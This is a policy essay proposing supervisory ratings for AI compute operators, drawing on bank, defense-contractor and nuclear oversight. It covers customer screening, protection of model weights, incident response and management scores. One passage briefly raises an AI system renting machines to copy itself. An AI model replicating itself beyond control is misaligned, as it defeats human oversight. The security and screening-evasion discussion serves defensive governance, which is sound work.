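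The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, objected more to how little the NRC did after a low score. Its *Reactor Oversight Process* explains that a poorly rated plant could be put on the NRC's Watch List, but that the old system provided for little beyond observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the system's last ten years on the list. Owners wanted more predictable grades and critics wanted the NRC to act on them, so both had reasons to prefer written rules.

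The new process assesses plants more often and in more detail. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* counts 24 assessed areas (17 indicators and the findings in seven cornerstones) and judges the process better than its predecessor. The group had some inside knowledge because the NRC appointed it to a panel that evaluated the pilot program, according to its later review (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2011).

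In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's new process, despite its additional indicators, had not identified the plant as a poor performer. In 2004 the GAO concluded that the NRC's inspections and assessments had produced inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant's condition. No indicator measured whether managers were postponing inspections and cleaning to keep the reactor running. The NRC later restored some of the role of inspectors' judgment, which the numerical process had reduced, by asking them to pay more attention to safety culture, meaning whether staff and managers put safety first.

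A 2006 GAO review found that reactor oversight had improved but still needed refinement. About 97% of more than 4,000 findings since 2001 were green, meaning they were of very low significance. A large majority of green findings is not surprising, since reactors are supposed to be safe. But when nearly all findings are green, it is hard to tell from the colors which of the acceptable plants are getting worse.

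In 2013 the GAO reported that the NRC's regional offices differed in how many low-level (green) findings they recorded, and that the agency had not adequately analyzed why. Some regions may have had worse plants. If inspectors were applying different standards, the effect on a reactor's column was probably limited, because green findings don't change it.

NRC staff have also proposed scaling back inspections. Power Magazine links the proposal to the industry's long experience (more than 4,000 reactor-years) and better safety margins. Fewer inspections may produce fewer findings, so plants could appear to improve without changing anything.

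### Judgment, secrecy and consequences

| | Information technology rating | Cleared-site rating | Reactor process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the grade | Judgment guided by written descriptions | Limits on serious vulnerabilities, then points | Numerical thresholds and colored findings |
| Who learns the result | The firm, the agencies and, in part, client banks | Mainly the contractor and the government | The public, except for some security details |
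| What happens next | Supervisors decide | Officials decide, up to loss of clearance | The matrix sets the response, with possible deviations |

Ratings with fixed thresholds still require judgment. Inspectors at cleared sites have to decide whether a vulnerability is systemic, and reactor analysts have to estimate risk. But fixed thresholds let everyone see which decision produced the grade. A reactor owner can dispute one assumption about a pump, while a technology provider rated 3 for management may have to dispute an examiner's whole impression of its managers.

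Thresholds also work only if there is something suitable to measure. The NRC can count emergency shutdowns because they are easy to detect, and engineers can model how equipment failures lead to core damage. DCSA can't rate a site by the number of secrets stolen from it, because the most skilled thefts go undetected. It looks for weaknesses instead, and someone has to decide how serious each one is.

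Publishing ratings works for reactors partly because a poor rating can't start a run, as it can at a bank. People who live nearby also have an obvious interest in a reactor's condition. But the NRC generally discloses only whether a security finding is green or worse, and withholds details that could help an attacker. DCSA doesn't publish a list of site grades, but contractors often announce their own superior grades, so the public hears mostly about good results.

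Preset consequences make it harder for a regulator to leave a plant on a watch list for years. They also give owners a reason to dispute how each problem is classified, as banks do when they are close to a 3. The NRC's matrix limits this incentive because its first responses are mild. A single white finding normally brings an extra inspection, whereas a single 3 for management can stop a bank's parent company from expanding.

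## What a compute operator's components could score

A rating for compute operators could have four components: customer screening, security, incident response and management. These components and the descriptions of what would earn a 1, a 3 or a 5 are illustrative. Examiners would score each component by judgment, as in banking. They would also run at least one test that doesn't depend on the operator's documents, because a well-written screening policy is weak evidence if nobody has tried to get past it.

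The idea of using operators as checkpoints comes from work that did not involve ratings. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapted the checks that banks run against money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave compute providers four roles: securing the infrastructure, keeping records of who uses it, verifying customers and their activities, and cutting off customers who break the rules. It also noted that recent AI rules lacked practical ways to catch violations, such as randomized spot checks. A rating would bring in inspectors who could run those checks on the operators themselves.

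### What customer screening should establish

Screening addresses the risk that someone will rent computing power to do harm they could not do with their own machines. Egan and Heim point out that a government can't recall a chip or control its use after export, whereas an operator can cut off access to a rented one at any time. An operator that doesn't know who is renting can make little use of that power.

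Egan and Heim would have operators collect a company's proof of incorporation, address and directors, and the details of every individual who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. Operators would check these details against government registries. They would also ask what the customer wants the computing power for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer sublets it to. Warning signs include unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. Egan and Heim also consider customers that are neither people nor companies, such as an AI system that tries to rent machines to copy itself.

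These checks would apply only above a threshold of computation, so most customers would never encounter them. Operators bill by the chip-hour, which lets them estimate a customer's total computation without looking at its data. An H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law on frontier models would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

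A customer can try to stay under the threshold by splitting the work, as money launderers split deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. Four companies that each rent 20 million chip-hours would exceed the threshold together but not separately. Chips have to exchange data constantly during training, so a training run is harder to split among rival operators than among four accounts in the same building. Egan and Heim suggest that operators share information about suspicious customers, but warn that antitrust law may restrict this.

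Ownership thresholds leave gaps too. A customer could have three owners on a government blacklist, each holding 20%. An operator that records only owners with at least 25% would miss all three unless one of them also had substantial control, even though together they own 60% of the company. An examiner should therefore check how operators add up small holdings, as well as whether they filled in the ownership form.

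After signing up, a customer may also be sold, start reselling its capacity, or switch from running an existing model to training a new one. Egan and Heim recommend continuing to monitor high-level usage for this reason. An operator that checks customers thoroughly at signup but never again could miss these changes.

### Where the American rules stand

American law doesn't generally require cloud companies to do all this. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed changing that in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The rule would have required American cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes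 Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

The identification requirement did not cover domestic customers, although Heim and colleagues argued that it should cover those using computing power at frontier scale. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal did not explain what a compliant "risk-based" program would involve and ignored how little some providers can learn about customers they reach through intermediaries. Both objections would apply to a rating. The second is harder to answer because an operator can't check who owns a customer if its reseller won't name that customer, though the operator can refuse to use such a reseller. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have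 finalized it since.

A second attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have limited China's access to computing power in data centers abroad, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and has not enforced it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS sent a follow-up rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

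Meanwhile, BIS has imposed screening through individual export licenses. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says the government has in practice applied many of the abandoned rule's requirements case by case. The clearest example is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China. The exporter must describe the buyer's customer screening and physical security and list intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass models trained on them to anyone the application didn't disclose. A data center in Shanghai that wants these chips must therefore explain its screening to the American government, which one in Texas normally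 need not do, although sanctions law applies to both.

Remote access remains the largest gap. Export rules do not generally stop a data center from renting advanced chips to a customer in a country where it could not ship them (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such rentals to foreign persons but leave the agency to decide which chips, countries and users to cover. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

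Congress may now settle part of this in its annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). One of them targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the group. A separate bill from June would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026).

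Ownership rules are also unsettled. BIS confirmed in 2026 that its license requirements apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so sellers need to trace a buyer's ultimate owners, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). A broader rule would extend restrictions to any company in which blacklisted parties together own at least half. BIS suspended that rule in 2025 during trade talks with China and set 10 November 2026 as the new effective date.

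With so few settled rules, a supervisor that only checked legal compliance would have little to score. Bank examiners can give a 3 for capital to a bank that exceeds the legal minimum, and a compute supervisor could expect more screening than the law requires. But it would need a clear mandate from Congress, or operators would reasonably complain that examiners were writing export policy.

### Testing whether the screening works

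An examiner would begin with the customer files. The largest operators may have only a few dozen customers above the threshold, so the examiner could read all of their files instead of a sample, then add some from customers just below the threshold and some from rejected applicants. For each file, the examiner would trace the owners again from independent sources and compare the customer's stated purpose with its billing records. A company that said it would run a chatbot but rented 50,000 tightly connected chips for two months was probably training a model.

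Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip design software, paid a combined $140 million in penalties and forfeitures in a settlement. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS said that Cadence had reason to know one of its customers was an alias of a blacklisted Chinese military university. Shipments to an associated company continued even after Cadence's legal team had identified the warning signs and worked to end the relationship. Checking only whether Cadence had a screening team would not have revealed this problem, so an examiner would also need to check whether shipments stop when the team finds warning signs.

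Examiners would learn more from trial applications than from old files. They would set up front companies with false papers, hidden owners or implausible purposes, and try to rent machines. GAO investigators tried this kind of test in 2007, when they used a fictitious company to obtain an NRC license for radioactive materials. They withdrew a similar application in Maryland after state officials said they would visit the company's premises, which did not exist.

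A few successful tests don't prove much, because an operator that approves 10% of fronts has a 12% chance of rejecting all 20 of 20 trial applications. Examiners can't pretend to be a customer spending $100 million, because a contract of that size takes months to negotiate. They could more realistically open small accounts, apply through resellers and then ask for more capacity, to see whether anyone repeats the checks.

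| Score | Illustrative description for customer screening |
|---|---|
| 1 | Staff know who owns, controls and actually uses every large account, including those that come through resellers. They notice changes quickly. Examiners' tests find only minor errors. |
| 3 | Staff verify identity at sign-up but often accept a stated purpose or a reseller's word without checking. Examiners find large customers whose owners or activities the operator can't explain. |
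| 5 | The operator is serving prohibited customers or large customers it can't identify, and is unable or unwilling to stop. Outside intervention is necessary immediately. |

The main weakness of these descriptions is the phrase "can't explain." A new AI company with unusual investors may be legitimate and still hard to explain, and an operator worried about its score might refuse it. Examiners should therefore also read the rejected applications, because an operator can look careful with little effort by turning away every foreign startup.

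### Security levels for model weights

The security component addresses theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) provides the most widely used scale, which defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
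| SL4 | Leading state agencies conducting routine operations |
| SL5 | Leading state agencies treating the theft as a top priority |

In the RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, SL3 is meant to stop about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, while SL5 is meant to stop 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights. The RAND report estimates how feasible each is for different attackers.

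Later work has focused on the top of the scale. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements, on the grounds that AI data centers need a standard that suits their work and allows for updates. It describes SL5 as protection that could "plausibly" thwart a top-priority state operation, and the qualifier is appropriate because nobody could prove such protection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nevo also expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. If that happens, defenses that stop criminals today may later fail against them, and a security rating will become outdated even if nothing at the site has changed.

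RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the methods and know-how behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal them. An operator can do less to prevent this kind of theft, because a researcher can give away an important technique in a short conversation. A rating for operators should probably focus on protecting weights and leave the protection of methods and know-how to the developer.

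### What the operator must protect and what the developer must

Heim and colleagues stress that the operator's protections can fail if the AI company neglects its own, so the two share responsibility. An examiner still has to decide whose score a weakness should affect. The division below is illustrative and assumes that the operator and the AI company are separate companies.

| Route for a thief | Mainly the operator's duty | Mainly the developer's duty |
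|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Guards, locks, cameras, destruction of old disks | Its own offices and laptops |
| Insiders | Technicians and administrators at the site | Researchers who can reach the weights |
| Networks | Separating customers, limiting outgoing data | Passwords, encryption keys, the model's public interface |
| Suppliers | Chips, network parts, maintenance contractors | Software libraries and outside data companies |

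If a thief uses a researcher's stolen password to download a model, the developer is mostly at fault. But the operator shares the blame if its equipment recorded terabytes going to an unfamiliar address and nobody checked the records. Each company may assume that the other is watching. An examiner could ask each separately who would notice a large download at 3 a.m., and compare the answers. At a site like Meta's, where one company is both developer and operator, both columns would count toward its score.

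The operator's share seems likely to grow. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but will probably move toward keeping them only inside data centers. That would remove some easy targets and make data center security more important.

A company can satisfy a rule about insiders on paper without reducing the risk. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes how Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. People handling sensitive data had to be American citizens or permanent residents, and Microsoft worked around this requirement with "digital escorts." Top Pentagon officials said they had not known about the program until journalists reported it, and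 Congress has since banned the practice. An examiner who asked only for the nationality of the people with official access might have found nothing wrong. A better check would have been to pick a few recent maintenance jobs and find out who decided what the escorts typed.

Supply chains are harder to inspect, because an examiner can't see inside a chip. In September 2026 members of Congress proposed barring Chinese-made optical transceivers, which carry data between machines in AI data centers, from sensitive government systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). The bill concerns government purchases, so it would not by itself stop a private operator from using the same parts. An examiner could at least check whether the operator knows where its parts came from and who can update their software. The examiner could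 also check the serial numbers on the racks against the purchase records, which would also reveal missing chips.

### From security levels to a security score

Giving a 1 for SL5, a 2 for SL4 and so on would be the simplest approach, but SL5 is so demanding that the whole industry might receive poor scores for years. A site that runs a modest model also doesn't need SL5. And the levels describe everything that protects the weights, including what the developer does, so an operator can't have a level by itself.

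A better approach would be to set a required security level for each site based on the most valuable model it holds, and score how well the operator's share of the defenses meets that level. The supervisor would have to raise the level when a customer moved a more capable model to the site, and tell the operator in advance.

The best test is a simulated theft, in which hired intruders try to steal a harmless file about the size of a model by any route they like. They might try an expired badge, bribe a volunteer playing a technician, or attack the cooling system's controls to get into the main network. This could be a fair test of SL3. No contractor can imitate 1,000 state experts with a billion dollars, so examiners would have to rely more on the design of the defenses for SL4 and SL5, and those scores would be less certain.

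| Score | Illustrative description for security |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator's defenses meet the required level on every route. Hired intruders fail, or staff stop them early. |
| 3 | At least one route has a significant weakness that an attacker at the required level could use, though other defenses would slow the theft and the operator can close the gap within months. |
| 5 | An attacker well below the required level could take the weights now, or a theft is under way that the operator can't stop. The weights may have to leave the building. |

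These descriptions deliberately give a lot of weight to a single bad route, because a thief who finds one unguarded way in doesn't need the other 37. An operator could therefore improve almost everything and still score a 3 because of one persistent problem, so the examiner's written explanation should record the progress.

### Incident response

Incident response covers how quickly an operator detects a problem, contains it and tells the people who need to know. The speed required depends partly on the bandwidth of the facility's outgoing connections. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in about 27 minutes. If the operator limits outgoing traffic from those machines to 10 megabits per second, copying it would take more than 18 days.

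A security team that answers an alarm within eight hours would be far too late in the first case, but in the second the thief would have less than 2% of the model by then. A site that serves millions of users or copies models to other sites may need faster connections, so examiners can't require the same limit on connection speed everywhere. But they can compare the operator's response time with the time a theft would take, which is more informative than comparing it with a fixed number of hours.

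Several laws and codes already set reporting deadlines, but most of those written for AI apply to developers.

| Rule | Who reports | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data center companies, among others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical infrastructure companies, once the final rule takes effect | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
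| US securities rules | Public companies | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most advanced models that have signed it | Five days for a serious security breach, such as stolen weights |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
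| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

An operator might not have to report a theft of model weights under any of these rules if the theft causes no obvious harm. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, and the operator may have no duty under that law because it isn't the developer. A public company might also decide that losing a customer's file is not material to its own shareholders. A supervisor would therefore need its own reporting rule for operators. The rule should require them to tell the affected customer as well as the government, because the customer's deadline may start only when it learns of the theft.

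When the clock starts matters as much as how long it runs. Suppose an alarm sounds at 9 a.m. on Monday and staff take until 9 a.m. on Thursday to confirm a break-in. If the operator has 72 hours from confirmation, it can wait until Sunday morning to report, six days after the alarm. Starting the clock at the first alarm would prevent this delay but produce many reports about faulty sensors. A compromise would be to require a one-line warning within 24 hours of a credible sign of a break-in, followed by a full report. NIS2 works roughly this way.

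Examiners could test an operator's incident response with unannounced drills. They would arrange for a harmless file to be sent out of the facility, then record when staff noticed, who had authority to cut the connection, and when the operator called the supervisor. The authority to disconnect is likely to be a weak point. A night-shift engineer may hesitate to cut off a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a written plan can't show whether the engineer would do it. Examiners would also compare the operator's logs with its past reports to look for unreported incidents.

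An operator deserves a 1 if its staff notice the drill, stop it before the whole file leaves, and report it accurately and on time. It might get a 3 if they find the copying too late to save the file, or if they stop it but need days to establish what the intruder touched. A 5 would go to an operator that learns of serious break-ins only from outsiders, can't contain them, or hides them. These descriptions are also illustrative. None of them depends on the number of incidents, because that would penalize operators that look for intruders.

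### Should management be a component?

The banks' complaints about the management rating are a reason not to copy it. Examiners of compute operators would find it even harder to rebut the charge of subjectivity, because they would have so few operators to compare. The other components also cover much of what a management score would measure. If the guards are badly trained, for example, the examiner can lower the security score without having to judge the chief executive.

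Yet some failures start above any one department. In June 2026 BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million over sales connected to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Miller & Chevalier reports that, according to BIS, Bosch's small American export compliance team did not have enough expertise or resources to deal with a new rule in 2020. Someone senior had decided how big that team should be.

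In another case, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over exports it made after moving some assembly and testing to South Korea to try to keep a newly blacklisted customer's business. BIS said the company's compliance staff had used a legal test that isn't in the export rules. That may have been an honest mistake, but an examiner would want to know whether those staff could have refused a plan that the sales department badly wanted, and the examiner couldn't learn that from a file check.

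Instead of scoring management separately, supervisors could count each uncorrected problem under the component it belongs to. This works for isolated problems but hides patterns. An operator might be late fixing one problem each in screening, security and incident response, all too small to change a score. If all three are late because the board refused to hire anyone for a year, that refusal is more worrying than any of its effects so far.

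On balance, a narrow component seems worth having, limited to three questions that examiners can't answer using the other components. Does the board receive bad news about screening and security promptly, and act on it? Can the head of security delay a contract or a new building without the sales department's consent? Do managers fix the problems identified earlier, and do the fixes last? The examiner would leave out general impressions of leadership, strategy and culture, although these may sometimes be the most revealing things an experienced examiner notices.

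The examiner can test the last question fairly objectively by picking 30 findings that managers have marked as fixed and retesting them. If 28 fixes still work, managers are probably telling the truth about the rest, but if 12 have failed, the examiner should distrust the whole list. For the second question, the examiner could ask for every case in the past two years in which security staff objected to a customer or a deadline, and see who won. Security staff shouldn't win every time, but the examiner should look more closely at a company where they have never won or never objected.

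For example, a 1 would describe an operator whose board acts on bad news, whose security staff can stop a risky deal, and whose repairs last. At a 3, warnings reach the board late or softened, sales managers often overrule security staff without recording why, and the same findings keep recurring. At a 5, managers conceal serious problems from the supervisor or refuse to correct them, so nobody can trust the operator's own reports. A 5 here would also cast doubt on the evidence behind the other three scores.

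### What to leave out

The operator's finances should not be a component. Lenders and credit agencies already study them, and a bankrupt data center doesn't set off a run on the others the way a failing bank can. Financial trouble may still affect safety, since an operator short of money might lay off guards or accept a customer it would normally refuse. The supervisor could treat a missed debt payment as a reason to inspect sooner without scoring it. It should also ask for a plan to close the site safely, because a stranger could buy disks containing model weights in a bankruptcy sale.

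The rating should also leave out the safety of customers' models. An operator usually can't tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and scoring this would pressure the operator to pry into customers' work. The rating should leave out electricity use, water use and noise too. These matter to neighbors, but other authorities can deal with them, and a good environmental record shouldn't make up for weak security.

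### The privacy objection

Customers may object that screening turns operators into government informants about private work. Customers' training data and code are trade secrets, and a rival could even infer from their use of computing power when a new model is coming. They may worry more if an examiner can read the files of several competing developers in one building. Heim and colleagues accept that governments must weigh new reporting duties against the potential for misuse and overreach.

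They reply that useful screening needs very little of this information. An operator already has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. According to Heim and colleagues, it can probably use these to tell large-scale training from the everyday running of a model, and to measure how much computation each used. Egan and Heim add that the type of cluster and the way its chips are connected, which customers specify when they order, also help distinguish the two. The operator doesn't need access to customers' code or data for either purpose. The scheme would cover a few large companies, not ordinary individuals, and privacy laws such as the EU's protect personal data more strictly than information about companies.

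This answers much of the objection, but operators who don't look inside a workload can't confirm what a customer is training or which data it uses. Heim and colleagues say such details can't currently be verified without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that further research on "confidential computing," which shields a customer's work even from the operator, will let customers prove specific facts about a workload without revealing the rest. Until then, a customer with clean ownership papers and a plausible story could train something dangerous without the operator noticing.

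An examiner should mark an operator down for ignoring a customer whose usage, as shown in billing records, plainly contradicts its stated purpose, but not for failing to read code that the operator promised not to read. The examiner can likewise inspect the operator's records without opening customers' data, and can use account numbers instead of names until an account needs a closer look.

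## Combining the scores and attaching consequences

A hypothetical compute operator screens its customers well, reacts quickly to alarms and has sensible managers, but guards one route to its customers' model weights badly. Examiners give it a 2 for customer screening, incident response and management, and a 4 for security. The 4 means that an attacker the site is supposed to stop could probably steal the weights, and that little else would slow the theft. The rules below for turning such scores into a composite rating and consequences are also invented, except where they come from banking.

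### Three ways to combine 2, 4, 2 and 2

The plain average of these scores is 2.5. An operator with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 2 has the same average, although it has two moderate problems and no serious one. Giving security more weight helps only a little. If security counted for 40% and the other components for 20% each, the average would be 2.8. Security would have to count for 75% for the average to reach 3.5 and round to 4, and the other scores would then hardly matter.

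CAMELS has guide limits instead. As worded in the May Federal Register notice, they usually allow the composite to be at most one grade better than the worst component. Under the same limits, the examiner would have to choose between a 3 and a 4 for the imaginary operator.

A capping rule would make such limits absolute. The strictest version sets the composite equal to the worst component score, so an operator whose worst score is a 4 gets a composite of 4, and the examiner has no discretion.

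| Method | Scores of 2, 4, 2, 2 | Scores of 2, 3, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Limits like those in CAMELS | 3 or worse | 2 or worse |
| Worst score | 4 | 3 |

### When one weak point is enough

The right way to combine the scores depends on whether the operator's defenses back each other up. Suppose a thief could take the weights by three separate routes, with yearly chances of success of 0.5%, 0.5% and 10%. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.995 × 0.995 × 0.90), or about 10.9%. Closing the first two routes would lower it only to 10%, while reducing the third to 0.5% would lower it to about 1.5%. The worst score is the best summary here because the third route accounts for nearly all the risk.

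Now suppose the only route passes through three layers of defense that each stop 90% of thieves. A thief gets through all three one time in 1,000. If one layer weakens and stops only half, the thief succeeds five times in 1,000, which is still rare. Some kind of average makes sense here, because strong layers make up for a weak one. But these figures hold only if the layers fail independently, and an administrator who holds the keys to all three could defeat them at once.

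An operator's four components are a mixture of these cases. Good customer screening can't make up for poor security, because it does nothing to stop a thief. Good incident response can, but only if staff act before the thief finishes copying the weights. A 2 for incident response is a good reason to choose a composite of 3 if limits on outgoing traffic mean that copying would take 18 days, but not if it would take 27 minutes.

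The worst-score rule also magnifies examiners' mistakes. Suppose an operator deserves a 2 on all four components, but examiners wrongly give a 3 one time in ten on each. If the mistakes are independent, the operator has a 34% chance of at least one undeserved 3, which would make its composite a 3 as well. Under the CAMELS limits, an operator with a single 3 can still get a composite of 2. The worst-score rule also gives an operator with one 4 and better scores elsewhere the same composite as an operator with a 4 on every component.

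A reasonable compromise would be to apply the worst-score rule only to 4s and 5s for customer screening and security, and to use limits like those in CAMELS for the rest. The imaginary operator would then get a 4. An examiner who preferred a 3 would have to give a written reason, such as slow outgoing connections, and persuade a second official. The FFIEC raised the reverse idea for banks, under which examiners would have to justify letting one component drive the composite.

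### What should follow from a bad score

The composite can determine how soon examiners return, but most other consequences should follow from the weak component. If one building is badly guarded, regulators have little reason to stop its operator from signing customers at other sites. The method of combining scores then matters less, because a 4 for security would have the same main effects whether the composite was a 3 or a 4.

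| Consequence | Possible trigger | What the rules could preset | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination interval | Composite rating | 12 months for a 1 or 2, six for a 3, three for a 4 or 5 | Earlier visits after a warning sign |
| Limit on new capacity | Security score of 4 or 5 at a site | No additional AI chips switched on there | Whether repairs are good enough to lift the limit |
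| Limit on high-risk customers | Screening or security score of 4 or 5 | No new very large customers, or no more valuable models | What to do about existing customers |
| Deadline to correct | Any component score of 3 or worse | 90 days by default | A longer or shorter time for a particular repair |
| Suspension | Usually a score of 5 | A date by which officials must decide | Whether to suspend, and how much of the site |

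The intervals are short because the sites grow quickly. At the recent pace, the largest site would have about 3.3 times as much computing capacity after 12 months, 1.8 times after six and 1.3 times after three.

A limit on new capacity would probably be the strongest incentive. If 50,000 new chips are waiting at the site and each would rent for $2 an hour, keeping them switched off costs the operator $2.4 million a day, or nearly $440 million over six months. An operator losing that much will repair the weak route quickly, but it will also contest the 4 strongly, and an examiner who wants to avoid the dispute may give it a 3. Customers might also move to a competitor with worse security. The supervisor could soften these effects by letting the operator use the new chips for work that doesn't need the higher security level.

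Deadlines need some flexibility because an operator can cancel old badges in an afternoon but may need a year to rebuild a network. Wills argues that supervisors' discretion gives companies a reason to cooperate, since being forthcoming can bring lighter oversight. A supervisor could, for example, give more time to an operator that reported a weakness itself than to one that waited for examiners to find it. The rules should set the extra time in advance, because examiners may otherwise favor managers they like.

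Suspension could happen in stages. The operator could first cut the outgoing connections of the machines that hold the weights, then stop the affected customer's work, and shut down the whole site only if neither was enough. The first step should be automatic when a theft is under way, because waiting an hour for an official could be too long. A full shutdown might interrupt a hospital's software, so a senior official should weigh the harm first. The law could prevent endless delay by requiring that official either to suspend operations within 72 hours of a 5 rating or to record why not. Bank supervisors face a similar duty to act or explain when a bank is critically undercapitalized, though they get 90 days.

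Suppose the imaginary operator's rating becomes final on 1 March. From that day the operator can't switch on more chips at the site or accept more valuable models there, but it can keep serving its existing customers and expand elsewhere. It has until 30 May to close the route, and examiners return by 1 June with hired intruders. If the intruders fail, the limits end; otherwise, the supervisor must decide whether to order the most valuable weights out of the building.

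### Putting a price on the risk

No fund insures the public against stolen model weights, so a poor score can't raise an insurance premium as it does at a bank. The simplest substitute is a license fee that depends on the rating. The OCC already charges the banks it supervises such a fee, separate from deposit insurance, to fund its work. It has long multiplied a bank's fee by 1.5 for a composite rating of 3 and by 2 for a 4 or 5.

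If the imaginary operator's basic fee were $2 million a year, its rating of 4 would add $2 million. A site with 100,000 chips renting at $2 an hour takes in about $1.75 billion a year, so the surcharge would be roughly 0.1% of revenue. That would pay for the extra inspections but wouldn't otherwise change much. A fee that reflected the danger might have to be far higher. If a 4 meant a 5% yearly chance of theft instead of 1%, and a theft did $10 billion of damage to outsiders, the extra expected damage would be $400 million a year. Nobody knows the actual chance of theft or the damage it would do, so a supervisor could not defend a fee of that size as an accurate price.

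If operators had to carry liability insurance, insurers would set the price. They lose money if they get it wrong, and they might send their own inspectors. But an insurer prices only the losses it may have to pay. If a theft could cause $10 billion of damage and the policy stops at $1 billion, the premium won't reflect the other $9 billion. It also won't reflect damage a thief does with the weights if the law doesn't hold the operator responsible for it. Insurers also often exclude attacks by foreign states, which are among the main threats here. They have few past thefts to learn from and would want to see the supervisor's rating. American bank agencies told banks in 2005 not to reveal their ratings to insurers who asked for them, so a law on compute operators would have to settle whether insurers may see the ratings.

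Nuclear reactor owners must carry private insurance and also contribute to a shared pool if the damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds that reactor's coverage. Compute facility operators could also adopt a pool like this, which would raise more money than one operator could alone and give each a reason to worry about its competitors' security.

With a bond, the operator deposits money that it loses if it breaks certain rules. Suppose it must deposit $200 million in government bonds that pay 4%, when it could have earned 9% by investing in its own business. The bond then costs it $10 million a year even if it never breaks a rule, and a larger bond for a worse score would raise that cost. Bonds work best for conduct that the supervisor can prove, such as refusing a retest or serving a customer on the sanctions list. They work badly for theft, because an operator that would lose $200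 million by reporting a theft has a strong reason to hide it. After a theft, the operator should therefore lose the money only if it hid the theft.

A limit on new capacity would probably be a stronger incentive than any of these prices. A modest fee to fund inspections and a bond against concealment both seem practical, but compulsory insurance would do little until the law settled who is liable for what.

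### Too few incidents to check the scores

Suppose ten facilities each have a 2% chance of a serious incident every year. Together they would average one incident every five years, but there is a 36% chance that none of them has an incident in a given five-year period.

This makes it almost impossible to check whether facilities rated 3 are riskier than those rated 2. Suppose five facilities rated 3 each have a 3% risk of an incident per year, and five rated 2 each have a 1% risk. Over ten years, the expected totals are 1.5 incidents in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Even though the ratings are right in this example, there is a 26% chance that the two groups have the same number of incidents and a 12% chance that the facilities rated 3 have fewer, so the record would fail to show the difference 38% of the time.

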